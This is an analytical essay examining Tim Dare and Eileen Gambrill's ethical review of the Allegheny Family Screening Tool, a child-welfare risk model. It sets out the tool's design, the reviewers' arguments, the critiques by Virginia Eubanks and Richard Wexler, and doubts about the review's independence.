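# Criticism of Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill's ethical review of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

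## What is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, and why did its ethical reviewers approve it?

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that helps staff at a child-protection hotline decide which families to investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using it in August 2016. The AFST is a predictive risk model, meaning that it uses existing records to estimate how likely a future event is for a person or family. It scores reports of suspected neglect from 1 to 20. A higher score means the family is more likely, judging by past records, to come back to the agency's attention or lose a child to foster care. Before the launch, the county commissioned an ethical review of the design. The two reviewers found it ethically appropriate, with conditions, and the county still cites that finding. Critics have since attacked the tool, and some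 have also attacked the review.

The reviewers were Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, worked briefly as a lawyer and has written on legal ethics, immunization programs and parental rights, according to a speaker's biography from the University of Otago. Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how professionals make decisions and wrote *Critical Thinking in Clinical Practice*. A research team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan, of Auckland University of Technology, built the AFST. The team ("the developers" from here on) included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California.

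### How a call becomes a score

A referral is a report to the hotline alleging that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. When a referral alleges abuse or severe neglect, Pennsylvania law requires an investigation to begin within 24 hours. The AFST matters for the other referrals, which staff can either screen in (send for investigation) or screen out (close without one). The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening* (2017) described these as calls about poor supervision, unsafe or unsanitary housing, truancy and drug use by a parent, and reported more than 10,000 of them in 2016. Staff screened out 52 percent in the six years before the tool was introduced, according to the developers' report in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*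 (2019).

*Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018), a New York Times Magazine article reprinted in the Irish Examiner, describes one referral from late November 2016. A preschool teacher called to report that a three-year-old had told him about a man bleeding and shaking on the floor at home. The mother's boyfriend had died there of an overdose. The screener searched the county's database and found allegations against the family going back to 2008, none of them substantiated. The new allegation did not meet the legal minimum for sending a caseworker, so he entered "Low risk" and "No safety threat". In most places the matter would have ended there, but in Allegheny County he still had to click the AFST icon.

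The software then matched the people in the referral (the children, their parents, any alleged perpetrator, and other adults in the home) to the county's records on them. The first version used records of child protection cases, jail bookings, juvenile probation, public benefits, and mental-health and addiction treatment. Screeners could already open these records one by one, but Hurley estimated that gathering them for this family would have taken hours, and a screener has an hour at most.

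The developers computed more than 800 variables for 76,964 past records, each covering one child in one referral. They kept as predictors the 112 variables that were reliably correlated with what happened next. These included recent placements, time on food stamps, and the number and ages of other children in the referral. Later versions used a different set of predictors.

The model ought to predict maltreatment, but much maltreatment is never recorded, and deaths and near-deaths, which are recorded, are too rare to model. So the developers used proxy outcomes, recorded events that stand in for the harm. One was placement, the removal of a child from home into foster care, within two years of a referral that staff screened in. The other was a new referral within two years of one that staff screened out.

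Each child gets a score for each outcome, which ranks the child by risk. A 20 for placement puts a child in the 5 percent at highest risk, but it does not mean that placement is probable. In the developers' data, 22 percent of the referrals in the top risk category led to a placement within two years. The screener sees only the highest score that any child in the referral received on either outcome.

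Above a certain placement score, the screen also shows the words "mandatory screen-in", a label the county later replaced with "high-risk protocol". The developers set that threshold to catch as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment, and about a quarter of past referrals fell above it. The county investigates these referrals by default, but a supervisor can override this, and the county documents and reviews each override. Supervisors often did so. While the first version was in use, from August 2016 to November 2018, staff investigated 61 percent of the "mandatory" referrals and 31 percent of those in the lowest category. Some families had too few records for the model to use, and roughly one referral in ten got no score.

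The three-year-old's family scored 19. The screener and his supervisor changed their minds and screened the referral in. The caseworker who visited would not have known the score, because the county withholds scores from investigators to avoid biasing them. She found little furniture and no beds, but there was food in the refrigerator and the children reported no worries. Two months later she learned that the mother had failed three drug tests, and the county obtained an emergency order and removed all three children.

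### The case for approval

Dare and Gambrill worked from two papers that the developers wrote in February and March 2016, so they judged the design without any results from its use. The Chronicle of Social Change reported before the launch that officials would make the review's findings central to the decision to go ahead. The public version, *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), came out the following spring with the county's reply.

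Dare and Gambrill's whole argument depends on comparing the AFST with hotline staff deciding without it. Staff were deciding whom to investigate before the tool existed, and they would continue to do so if the county dropped it. They made mistakes, and some of those mistakes reflected bias. The tool should therefore be judged by whether it does better or worse than unaided staff, and the fact that it will sometimes be wrong is not an objection to it.

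The second premise is that the tool does better. Dare and Gambrill state that predictive risk models make fewer errors than older checklists or even very good professionals relying on experience. They add that the models are more transparent, since anyone assessing one can work out its likely error rates. These claims are about predictive risk models in general, and the reviewers cite no study to support them at that point. The county had some local evidence. An older web page from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, reports that before the tool, staff screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. But the model supplied the risk rankings, so these figures alone show only that its rankings differed from staff decisions. A more informative county figure is that 1 percent of the lowest-risk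 referrals that staff screened in led to a placement within two years.

Dare and Gambrill infer that a more accurate tool produces fewer false positives (families rated high risk where the predicted harm does not follow) and fewer false negatives (families rated low risk where it does). This holds if the county investigates about as many families as before. Suppose staff investigate 100 families and the harm would have followed in 10 of them. If a better method of choosing families raises the 10 to 15, false positives fall from 90 to 85 and false negatives fall by five. If the county also changes how many families it investigates, one kind of error can rise while the other falls, and the reviewers acknowledge that moving the threshold has drawbacks of its own. Fewer errors of both kinds would mean fewer families wrongly stigmatized and fewer lost chances to protect a child. The reviewers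 therefore find it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument available.

One issue Dare and Gambrill consider is consent. The people in the county's records gave their information for other purposes, such as getting treatment or benefits, and some had no real choice about giving it. Dare and Gambrill concede that meaningful consent to this new use is difficult and perhaps impossible to obtain. The developers had at first considered scoring every child at birth, but the reviewers write that there is no independent reason to set aside the usual expectation of consent for a newborn. They argue that a call to the hotline gives "at least some grounds" for looking further. Waiting for a call also means that the county opens fewer families' records.

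They add that if the county was already entitled to consult these records, the tool only does something permitted more effectively. But they say the strength of this argument depends on whether a diligent screener could in principle have found the same information. The argument relies heavily on "in principle", given the hours that Hurley describes.

The reviewers also compare the tool with existing practice when they discuss stigma. They grant that a high-risk label can burden people for things they never go on to do, that it tends to fall on people society already disapproves of, and that it may increase the risk it describes. But they argue that staff drew damaging conclusions from poverty long before there was a score. They think the tool is better on balance if access to the scores is tightly controlled and staff are trained.

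Dare and Gambrill discuss race at the greatest length. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with the child welfare system, and once referred they were more likely to be screened in and placed. A model that learns from such records will rate Black children as higher risk. The developers left race out as a predictor, but they acknowledged that other predictors, such as criminal justice history, correlate with it. The worry is disparate impact, the legal term for when a rule or tool that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group. Dare and Gambrill think the disparity may be a concern if it reflects bias, but may not be if it reflects greater need, perhaps because race correlates with disadvantage. They note that the developers' research seemed to show that poverty alone could not explain the disparity.

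Dare and Gambrill then consider the comparison most likely to discredit the tool, which is with police stop-and-search. Officers stop young Black men more often, so they find more offenses and make more arrests among them. A model trained on those arrests then rates young Black men as higher risk, which leads police to stop them again. Dare and Gambrill admit that the AFST may likewise "overstate the actual risk status" of a family with a history with child protection services. But they argue that a home visit lets caseworkers find out the family's real situation, and that any intervention after it is meant to help, whereas another police stop does nothing to correct the first. They therefore think that the objection to biased data holds in punitive settings but not against the AFST.

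So the reply to the charge of bias holds only if investigations are accurate and are a form of help. In the case Hurley followed, the investigation found something that the first visit had missed. But it also ended with a police officer at the door and three children leaving with a near stranger, and a parent might not see that as help.

### The conditions, and the county's answer

Dare and Gambrill conclude that using the AFST is ethically appropriate "subject to the recommendations in this report". Several of these concern staff. The county must train them to understand that the scores are only predictions, that the tool will misclassify some families, and that people tend to look for evidence that confirms a score they have already seen. Experienced professionals must still be able to use their own judgment. Only trained people who need the scores should see them, and the county should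 have protocols for using information about relatives who are peripheral to the call.

The more demanding conditions concern what happens after a family is scored. Intervention should be supportive, effective, and no more intrusive than necessary. The reviewers base the requirement of effectiveness on the World Health Organization's principles for medical screening, one of which is that there should be a treatment for the condition being screened for. Dare had argued in an earlier review for New Zealand that child protection meets this test, but he and Gambrill seem less confident in their joint review. They ask what good it does to diagnose more asthma if nobody then does anything effective about it. The county must also commit to ongoing monitoring and provide adequate resources. The reviewers insist that the county must not use the tool as an opportunity to cut child protection budgets,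 since the tool is justified by benefits that cost money to deliver.

In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepted the review's conclusions. It agreed, "most importantly", that deciding not to use the most accurate predictor of risk would itself raise "significant ethical issues". It also endorsed the review's comparison of the tool with existing practice and its distinction between protective and punitive intervention.

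The reviewers called the difficulties with consent and privacy significant but gave reasons for thinking them manageable. The county went further, saying it did not consider them "relevant concerns" because screeners could already see the data, the county owned it, and the scores went only to people who would have used the data anyway. The county's response contains no protocol for information about peripheral relatives.

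It gave more detail on training and monitoring. Staff had received three hours of training, including group discussion of real referrals and their scores. Two outside evaluations would examine how the county put the tool into practice and what effects it had, and the developers would revisit the model within a year. Official policy was that a score should never override a worker's judgment about whether to investigate. That is hard to reconcile with the label "mandatory screen-in", and with the county's older web page, which told the public that calls scoring at the highest levels "must be investigated". The override figures suggest that supervisors followed the policy.

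The county said it shared the concern about effective help, but it defined the intervention resulting from a score as the investigation itself, with services provided later to those who proved to need them. This does not answer the asthma question, which was about the treatment, not a further test. The county did not address resources in its response.

On the question of race, Dare and Gambrill were reassured by evidence about field screens, preliminary checks that staff had to make before screening out any referral involving a child under seven. Screeners were more inclined to screen Black children out when the check was compulsory, and more inclined to screen them in when it was not. Although this reassuring evidence was about compulsory checks, the county limited those to children of three and younger when the AFST went live, and widened the use of discretionary ones. It listed this small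 change among the features it had designed with ethics in mind.

### The short version

Most people who have heard of the review know it from a sentence or two. The older county page reported that Dare and Gambrill had found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives, and that not using the most accurate measure would raise ethical issues, but it left out their conditions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current page, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, is even shorter and says the main reason was that the tool "improved accuracy compared to prior approaches". The past tense is misleading because the reviewers wrote before anyone had used the tool on a live call.

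The press went further. Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), a critic of the tool, collected examples in NCCPR's *Predictive analytics in Pittsburgh child welfare* (2018). An opinion article in the Post-Gazette said the reviewers had determined that "declining to use it would be unethical". Hurley's article said more cautiously that not using the program "might be unethical". Dare and Gambrill's own claim was weaker than the first and more general than both. They saw "significant ethical issues" in not using the most accurate measure, whichever that might be, and they approved this one on the understanding that the county would train its staff, monitor the results and pay for effective help.

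Dare was partly responsible for the stronger reading. "There is a real worry that not using this technology is unethical," he told The Chronicle of Social Change before the launch. In the same interview, he also raised the lack of informed consent and the question of who would see the scores.

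## What did Virginia Eubanks object to, and how did the county answer?

The best-known attack on the AFST is a chapter of *Automating Inequality* (2018) by Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany. Her book examines three computer systems in American public services. In Indiana, a project to automate welfare eligibility denied benefits to many people who qualified, and in Los Angeles, a scoring system matches homeless people with scarce housing. The third case is Allegheny County, where she says officials had behaved best. Stephanie Wykstra's review of the book, *Let Them Eat Efficiency* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), quotes her calling the AFST the "best-case scenario for predictive risk modeling in child welfare" and "one of the most dangerous things I've ever seen".

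Eubanks spent a year reporting on the tool. She interviewed officials, including department administrators Marc Cherna and Erin Dalton, talked to families who live under systems of this kind, and sat in the call center. *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families* (2018), an excerpt from her book published in Wired, opens there in late November 2016, the same month as the referral that Hurley followed. Eubanks shares a desk with a screener, Pat Gordon, and they look at the records of two poor, white families in Pittsburgh. In both cases the caller was a mandated reporter, a professional whom the law requires to report suspected harm. Eubanks and Gordon compete to guess each family's AFST score.

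Race cannot explain a gap between the scores of two white families, so the exercise draws attention to the county's other records on them. It can also show whether the model weighs those records as an experienced screener would. If the model and the screener differ, the exercise cannot show which is right, because that would require following both families for the two years the score covers.

Wired published the excerpt on January 15, 2018, and the county issued an unsigned statement on January 31. Years later, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still described the statement on its older web page as a correction of "numerous inaccuracies". Eubanks (2018) replied on her website on February 16. In August the department addressed most of the same points in its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). Eubanks restated her case that November in a Scientific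 American article, *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*. Neither her reply nor her article mentions Dare and Gambrill. She criticizes the tool, but several of her objections bear on premises that their review relied on.

### Whose lives are on file

Eubanks's most basic objection is that the county's data warehouse mainly covers people who use public services. In Scientific American, she gives the examples of a family that hires a nanny and a parent who sees a doctor about an addiction. The county has no record of either if they pay themselves or use private insurance, but it does have a record of a parent who gets the same treatment from a public program. The model may therefore miss maltreatment in richer homes, and it has more records to count against poorer ones. Eubanks calls this "poverty profiling", by analogy with racial profiling, because it exposes families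 to extra scrutiny for being poor.

County officials have not disputed the facts. "We definitely oversample the poor," Dalton told Eubanks, adding that the data could still help protect children. Bruce Noel, who oversees the screeners, acknowledged in the Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) that the people his office deals with would get higher scores than white middle-class people, who have less to do with public systems.

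Figures in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) give the objection some support. While the first version of the tool was in use, staff investigated 23 percent of the referrals that had too few records to score, compared with 31 percent of those with the lowest scores. A family with no history may be safer, so some of that gap may be justified. But when staff investigated, they accepted 29 percent of the unscored referrals for services, not far below the 35 percent for low-scoring ones.

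Eubanks adds that families may respond by not seeking help. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *How algorithms worsen inequality*, she described parents who feel that asking for any public resource could raise their score, or even their children's scores when they become parents. A Pittsburgh family lawyer told the Associated Press that clients had asked whether the system was watching them because they used public assistance, and that she could not answer. Dalton also worried about discouraging parents from seeking services, which was partly why she opposed giving them their scores. These accounts don't show how many families stay away.

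### Placement as a stand-in for harm

The second objection concerns the proxy outcomes. Eubanks writes that placement is a decision by the agency and the courts and is not the same as maltreatment. She grants that the developers had little choice, but she thinks the predictions can help cause the outcomes they predict. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing the book in SIAM News (2018), quotes her account of how this happens. A high score brings an investigation, the neighbors notice and call the hotline again, and the agency and the judge then expect more of the parent. If she loses her children, that can be counted as another successful prediction.

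The county withholds scores from the courts as well as from investigators, so the score itself cannot make a judge tougher, which weakens one step in this account. The rest of the loop can happen without the judge seeing the score, because an investigation leaves a record and earlier records feed later scores. The county confirms in its August FAQ that earlier reports count toward a score even if no one substantiated them. State rules limit how long this lasts by requiring the county to erase an unfounded report after one year and 120 days.

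The county replied that its proxies do not merely reflect its own decisions. A judge orders each placement, with lawyers representing the parents, the child and the county, so the county considers placement "reasonably independent" of its child welfare system. The other proxy, re-referral, depends on community members calling the hotline.

The point about judges has some merit, but judges rule only on families that reach the court, usually because the agency investigated them. The point about callers is weaker, because a neighbor's call may be independent of the county and still be malicious or prejudiced. The developers came to much the same view. In their 2019 report on the second version for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they dropped re-referral as an outcome. They explained that high re-referral scores could reflect custody disputes, that referral was the most racially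 disproportionate step in the process, and that the re-referral score added nothing to the placement score in predicting injuries. They also acknowledged "valid concerns" that a model trained on placement might predict the system's response rather than the underlying risk.

The developers answered those concerns by linking referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most of the county's children, not only those on public programs. According to the August FAQ, 0.65 percent of children with a placement score of 20 had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of those with a score of 1. For the tool's second version, the developers found that the odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after high-risk referrals as after all others.

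As a check, the developers ran the same comparison for cancer, which maltreatment does not cause. If high scores went with cancer too, they might just reflect poorer health or more hospital use. Across all children, the odds of cancer were 1.23 times as high, a difference small enough to be chance. But among children who were not Black, they were 1.68 times as high, more than the 1.60 for abusive injury in the same group. The developers concluded that the tool was "accurately identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only", but their figures do not support the word "only".

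The hospital data show that children with high scores get hurt more often, so the strongest form of Eubanks's objection, that the model predicts only caseworkers' behavior, is wrong. But poverty may also raise the risk of injury, and the data cannot separate its effect from that of maltreatment.

A later paper, *AI Mismatches* (2025), adds that the proxy is hard to use in practice because the score concerns long-term risk, while hotline workers concentrate on whether the child is safe now. The county's public descriptions of the score have also become less exact. In a summary of its risk models, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) still described the target as a judge's order to remove the child within two years. The department's current web page says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm".

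### Do benefits raise a score?

Eubanks wrote in *Scientific American* that the model treats using public benefits as a risk to children. The county had already replied that for 45 percent of families, benefits such as food stamps were "protective", meaning these families scored lower than similar families without them.

Benefits could raise or lower a family's score because the first version of the tool used logistic regression, which multiplies each predictor by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Several predictors involved benefits, and the county says their effect depended on who had received what, how recently and for how long. Suppose a mother's current food stamps had a weight of −0.2 and an alleged perpetrator's past cash assistance had a weight of +0.3. Benefits would then lower the total by 0.2 for a family with only the first record and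 raise it by 0.1 for a family with both.

Eubanks inferred from the county's figure that using public services did raise the score for the other 55 percent of families, which she called "the majority". This does not follow, because some of those families may have received no benefits (if the 45 percent is a share of all families), and for others the weights may have cancelled out. She also applied a figure about benefits to public services in general, which include the mental-health and addiction treatment that the figure left out.

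But the county's figure does not refute her objection. It counts the families whose scores were lower because they received benefits, but does not measure how much benefits raised other families' scores. It also compares families on benefits with similar families who are not. A family on benefits could score lower than a similar family without them and still score higher than a middle-class family with the same troubles but no public record of them.

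The predictors' weights would have cleared up part of this dispute. Eubanks credited the county with publishing its list of predictors, but she said the county and the developers had refused her direct request for the weights, without which outsiders could not tell which predictors raised a score. The August FAQ did not include the weights. In April 2019 the developers wrote that anyone could request the second version's weights from the county. This made the tool more open, but it came too late to help with the dispute, because the second version no longer used benefit records.

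### "Automatic" investigations

Eubanks had also written that a high enough score "automatically triggers an investigation". The county called this false. She answered that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. According to the August FAQ, staff screened in 63 percent of referrals with a "mandatory" score in the tool's first full year. Both sides were describing the same rule. "Automatic" is a fair word for the default, but readers of the excerpt could easily have missed that supervisors set it aside in more than a third of cases.

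Eubanks also took the overrides as a sign of an unacceptable error rate. The county had acknowledged that staff screened out about 30 percent of the highest-risk cases, which she described as "thrown out as baseless". But nobody has visited the family when a supervisor screens out a referral, so the decision doesn't show that the score was wrong. The supervisor is largely judging the current allegation, while the score estimates the chance of placement over two years, so a case can have both a weak allegation and a high long-term risk.

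The county's 2019 explanation fits this reading. Many of the overrides involved older children, whose referrals did "not feel like abuse/neglect" to the screeners. Their scores were high because they had long histories with the agency, and the hospital data suggested that they faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. The county wondered whether they needed some other kind of help outside child protection. If so, a supervisor could be right not to send an investigator even when the score was accurate about the risk.

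The investigators' findings are better evidence than the overrides, because investigators did not know the scores. Of the referrals they investigated under the first version, they accepted 45 percent of the "mandatory" ones for services, compared with 35 percent of those with low scores. The ranking has some value on this measure, but the difference is modest for a score that can decide whether a family is investigated.

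Eubanks asked for clearer information about errors and about any plans to restrict staff discretion, which Hurley had reported were coming. On errors, the August FAQ gave a figure of 70 percent and said that an earlier, higher figure had been overstated. The 70 percent is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen referral that led to placement above one that did not, and guessing would give 50 percent. A parent cannot learn from it how often a high score is wrong. On discretion, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote in 2019 that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence" with the model, and that it was considering a stronger approach. Her concern about discretion was therefore reasonable, although the overrides did not prove her point about error.

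### Dare's earlier answer

Dare does not appear to have replied to Eubanks in print. But he had already answered the objection about benefit data in New Zealand, where a government white paper on child abuse relied on a University of Auckland risk model that used welfare and child-protection records. Dare, an author of a report on using such records to find children at risk, defended the model in the NZ Herald. Of the children born between 2003 and 2006, he wrote, 11,878 had been maltreated by age five, and 83 percent of those came from families that had received a benefit before the child turned two. He accepted that the model could not cover victims whose families had never been on a benefit, and that most children it did cover would never be maltreated. In his view these were reasons to think carefully about how to use the predictions, not "reasons to ignore the predictive power the tool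 does offer". He added that more accurate prediction might free up money to find the children the model missed.

Dare's argument answers the complaint about incomplete data well, because a method that finds some children in danger still has value even if it misses others. It answers the complaint about unequal scrutiny less well. The 83 percent is a share of known cases, and if the authorities watch families on benefits more closely, they will discover more of the maltreatment there. His argument also makes more depend on how an agency uses the score. Allegheny County uses it to trigger the default investigation, which is what Eubanks objects to.

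Eubanks says little about how the tool compares with staff working without it, the comparison Dare and Gambrill thought decisive. Wykstra asks what evidence would satisfy Eubanks that the AFST was fairer or more accurate than human judgment alone, and finds no clear answer in the chapter. Davis thinks it is unclear whether the AFST does worse than any other system, but he sees no reason to be confident that its benefits outweigh its harm to the poor. Eubanks does offer part of a comparison in *Scientific American*, where she argues that most racial bias enters through the public's calls and very little through screeners, so limiting screeners' discretion could remove a check on callers' prejudice. If she is right, unaided staff were a better alternative than Dare and Gambrill assumed.

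### The benefit records come out

The second version of the AFST does not use records of food stamps or cash assistance. In their report for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the developers said the benefits data had changed over time and no longer matched the data behind the first version. The county did not present the change as a concession to Eubanks or anyone else. The developers also removed most of the mental-health and addiction predictors for a similar reason, but said they were working to bring those back. They announced no such plan for the benefits data.

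Poverty also remained a factor in the model. The new predictors included the mother's education, the local poverty rate, and whether Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, had paid for the child's birth. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that American Civil Liberties Union researchers who had studied both versions found much of the design unchanged.

Removing the benefit records weakens one defense of using them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the developers have argued that data on the use of public programs may be justified because it makes predictions more accurate. Yet the second version scored 76 percent on a measure of ranking, up from the 70 percent the county had reported for the first. The developers had also changed the statistical method and added other data, so the benefit records may still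 have been useful, but the county could do without them and still have a model it considered an improvement.

The county came closer to accepting Eubanks's first objection in 2022, when Dalton told the Associated Press that the county was considering adding private insurance data to learn more about middle-class and richer families. That would make scores more comparable across incomes by collecting records on more families, whereas Eubanks wanted the county to stop using poor families' records in this way.

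## Was the ethical review independent, and do its arguments hold?

Richard Wexler criticized the ethical review, whereas Eubanks criticized only the tool. Wexler is the executive director of NCCPR, an advocacy group that campaigns to keep children with their families. In the 1990s he sat on the committee that recommended Marc Cherna to run the county's human services department. In March 2018 he still praised Cherna's record and was not yet an opponent of the department.

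In a post for NCCPR that month, Wexler objected that the county had called the review independent even though Dare had co-written papers with Vaithianathan, who led the tool's design. He compared this to a baseball umpire who also coaches for one of the teams and has written a handbook with its manager. Wexler also found the review "startlingly superficial". It was nine pages long and had few citations, all of them, he said, to work by Dare or the designers. He accepted that Dare might still be objective, but complained that the county could have found two scholars with no ties to the developers. He suggested Emily Keddell of the University of Otago, who had already reviewed some of Vaithianathan's work less favorably. A reviewer who has criticized the designers is open to much the same doubt as one who has worked with them, but that does not affect Wexler's main complaint.

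Wexler made two mistakes. He placed Vaithianathan at Dare's university, the University of Auckland. She had worked there in 2012, but by the time of the Allegheny contract she was at Auckland University of Technology, a separate institution. NCCPR's *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022) still described one of the reviewers as a "faculty colleague" of one of the tool's creators. He also misdescribed the reference list, which has six entries: two by Dare, two by Gambrill (one with a co-author) and two by the developers. Correcting this hardly helps the review, because Dare and Gambrill cite only their own work and that of the developers they were reviewing. Their claim that predictive models make fewer errors than experienced professionals therefore has no outside support.

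Wexler was right about the co-written papers, and Dare's tie to the AFST team was closer than Wexler made it sound. Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2012), in *Vulnerable Children*, tested whether New Zealand's benefit and child-protection records could predict which children would suffer maltreatment by the age of five. Their model was the forerunner of the AFST. Dare was one of the study's seven authors, and the county later listed five of the other six as members of the AFST team.

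### Who won the contract

Wexler missed a more direct connection. By the developers' account, Dare and Gambrill belonged to the group that bid for the project. In their 2017 report for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the developers write that a consortium of researchers submitted a proposal in 2014 and that "this team" won the contract that fall. They list Gambrill as a member from Berkeley and Dare as a member from Auckland.

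The county has described the arrangement differently. In its preface to the same publication, it lists six members of the team, leaves out Dare and Gambrill, and then introduces them as the people who reviewed the model. In its response to the review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services called them "an independent team of ethicists", and the department still calls their analysis independent on its current web page. But in 2019 the department wrote that researchers from four universities, including Berkeley and Auckland, "were awarded the contract and conducted the work". Auckland could refer to Irene de Haan, a social-work lecturer on the team, but Gambrill is the only person from Berkeley whom the county or the developers name.

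Allegheny County's *Award Details* lists the contract at $500,000. The county's 2019 cost breakdown gives that sum to Auckland University of Technology for designing the model, and lists the software and two evaluations separately. It doesn't list the ethical review, so it is unclear who paid the reviewers, or whether anyone did. Attention to ethics may have helped the team win the contract. A slide on the tender in a presentation by Culhane (2023) lists "concern with ethical issues" among the Auckland team's strengths, along with experience and support with implementation.

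The winning proposal would show what role the bidders had in mind for Dare and Gambrill. Perhaps they were always meant to be the project's ethicists, and by "independent" the county meant only that they neither built the model nor worked for the department. Having ethicists inside a project has some merit, because they can influence the design before it is fixed. The developers say that in mid-2015 they settled on scoring hotline calls as the most promising, ethical and readily implemented option. If Dare and Gambrill contributed to that choice, they may have done some good, but they were then reviewing a decision they had helped to make.

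The county held its evaluators to a stricter standard, awarding the two evaluations through a second tender to Stanford University and the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates, neither of which had designed the tool. The ethical review was not independent by that standard. Dare and Gambrill should also have told readers about their connection, but they write of "the consortium of researchers led by Vaithianathan" as though they had no part in it.

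A lack of independence would not make Dare and Gambrill's arguments wrong. Anyone can read an ethical argument and check whether the conclusion follows, which is not true of a laboratory result. But the county's web pages and the press mostly reported the verdict as two experts' finding, without the reasoning, so their readers could judge it only by who the experts were.

### The New Zealand review and its referees

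Dare had been in a similar position before. *Vulnerable Children* called for a full ethical evaluation of its model before anyone used it, and Dare wrote that evaluation. *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (Dare, 2013) concluded that the model was ethically justified if the government followed his 17 recommendations. His introduction credits the study to "a cross-university team of researchers" and does not mention that he was one of them.

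In other respects, this earlier review answers Wexler's complaint about thinness. It runs to more than 60 pages, and in the Allegheny review Dare and Gambrill refer readers to it for the full discussion of screening principles. Three outside referees assessed it, and all approved. In *Referee's Report* (2013), Archard, a philosopher at Queen's University Belfast, commended it "without any significant reservations". In the Monash University Centre for Human Bioethics' *Referee report on Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (2013), the bioethicist Justin Oakley called it thoughtful and very comprehensive. Dare's connection to the 2012 study was no secret, since Oakley's reference list names him as a co-author.

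The third referee had more serious doubts. In *Downie Review*, Downie also found the analysis rigorous but objected to its treatment of consent. Dare had suggested that parents who filled in a benefit form had arguably agreed to this use of their data, because the form mentioned the care and protection needs of children. Downie called this reading "a stretch" and doubted that applicants understood that the government might use their answers to class them as a danger to their children. Downie thought the government should admit the limit on people's autonomy and justify it by the benefits to children, but did not conclude that using the data would be unethical.

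Downie also wanted continued involvement from ethicists while officials decided how to use the model, a check on the conditions after five years, and a duty to minimize every invasion of privacy, not just those that "could appear discriminatory". Dare's final recommendations, dated three months after the other two referees reported, omit the first two and still limit the privacy duty to invasions that could appear discriminatory.

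In giving his support, Archard assumed, as Dare did, that the model was accurate and that early help works. He noted that the moral costs might matter more if either assumption was false, but he thought it harmless to make them because he judged those costs to be small. One reason he gave was that families would deal with professionals voluntarily. He wrote that the proposal might have costs, but "these are not a loss of liberty".

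The referees' approval does not extend to Allegheny County, because they had approved a way of deciding which families to offer help. Dare's eleventh recommendation was that engagement with high-risk families should be voluntary, and Oakley thought the case for it was well made. In Allegheny County, a high score leads by default to an investigation, which parents cannot simply decline.

### Is an investigation a kind of help?

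The difference matters most for the review's answer on race. Dare and Gambrill argued that the objection to police stop-and-search data does not apply to the AFST, because the home visit establishes the family's true level of risk and any intervention is meant to help.

The first reason does not distinguish the two cases, because a police search also establishes the truth about the person searched. An officer who finds nothing learns that the suspicion was mistaken, but that does not make the search harmless or make it fair to choose people by race. Dare and Gambrill also point out that a stop is not designed to prevent further stops. But an investigation does not reliably prevent further investigations either, because the referral that led to it counts toward the family's later scores until the county erases it.

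So the contrast has to depend on help, but the county undercut its own reviewers' argument by treating the investigation itself as the "intervention". Under the first version of the tool, investigators accepted for services fewer than half of the "mandatory" referrals they looked into, and the other families got only an investigation as a result of their score.

The county later hired Michael Veale, a technology-policy researcher, to review a different model. In *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, Veale (2019) wrote that opening a child welfare investigation involves "wielding the power of the state against a private citizen", even if an algorithm only partly informed the decision. He was explaining why voluntary services need less justification, and he did not mention stop-and-search. But if he is right, the AFST belongs on the coercive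 side of the line that Dare and Gambrill drew.

Dare had made much of this argument himself in 2013. He favored keeping engagement voluntary partly because compulsion could do harm, threatened the rights of people who had done nothing wrong, and would likely fall hardest on minority groups, who would probably be over-represented among families with high scores. Dare and Gambrill don't explain in the Allegheny review why these worries should count for less there. Dare could reply that a hotline call provides some evidence about the particular family, which is a fair reason to look into the call but doesn't make the inquiry a form of help.

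A lawsuit against the county and a hospital system gives some idea of how an investigation can feel. NCCPR reported that two Black mothers alleged the hospitals had passed on confidential information about drug use and the county had then investigated them without good grounds. One said that a caseworker inspected her entire home, questioned her 11-year-old daughter, and pressured her into attending a session with a drug treatment program by warning of a report to a judge. These are allegations, and the AFST did not prompt either investigation. But a parent who described an investigation this way would not recognize the distinction between protective and punitive intervention.

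Dare and Gambrill could make a better argument, which they touch on when they warn against responses to racial disparity that make things worse for children who might be helped. A police search mainly concerns the person searched, but an investigation may protect a child who cannot ask for protection. That could justify a good deal of intrusion on parents. But this argument requires counting the investigation as a burden and showing that children benefit enough to outweigh it, which the contrast with stop-and-search seemed to make unnecessary.

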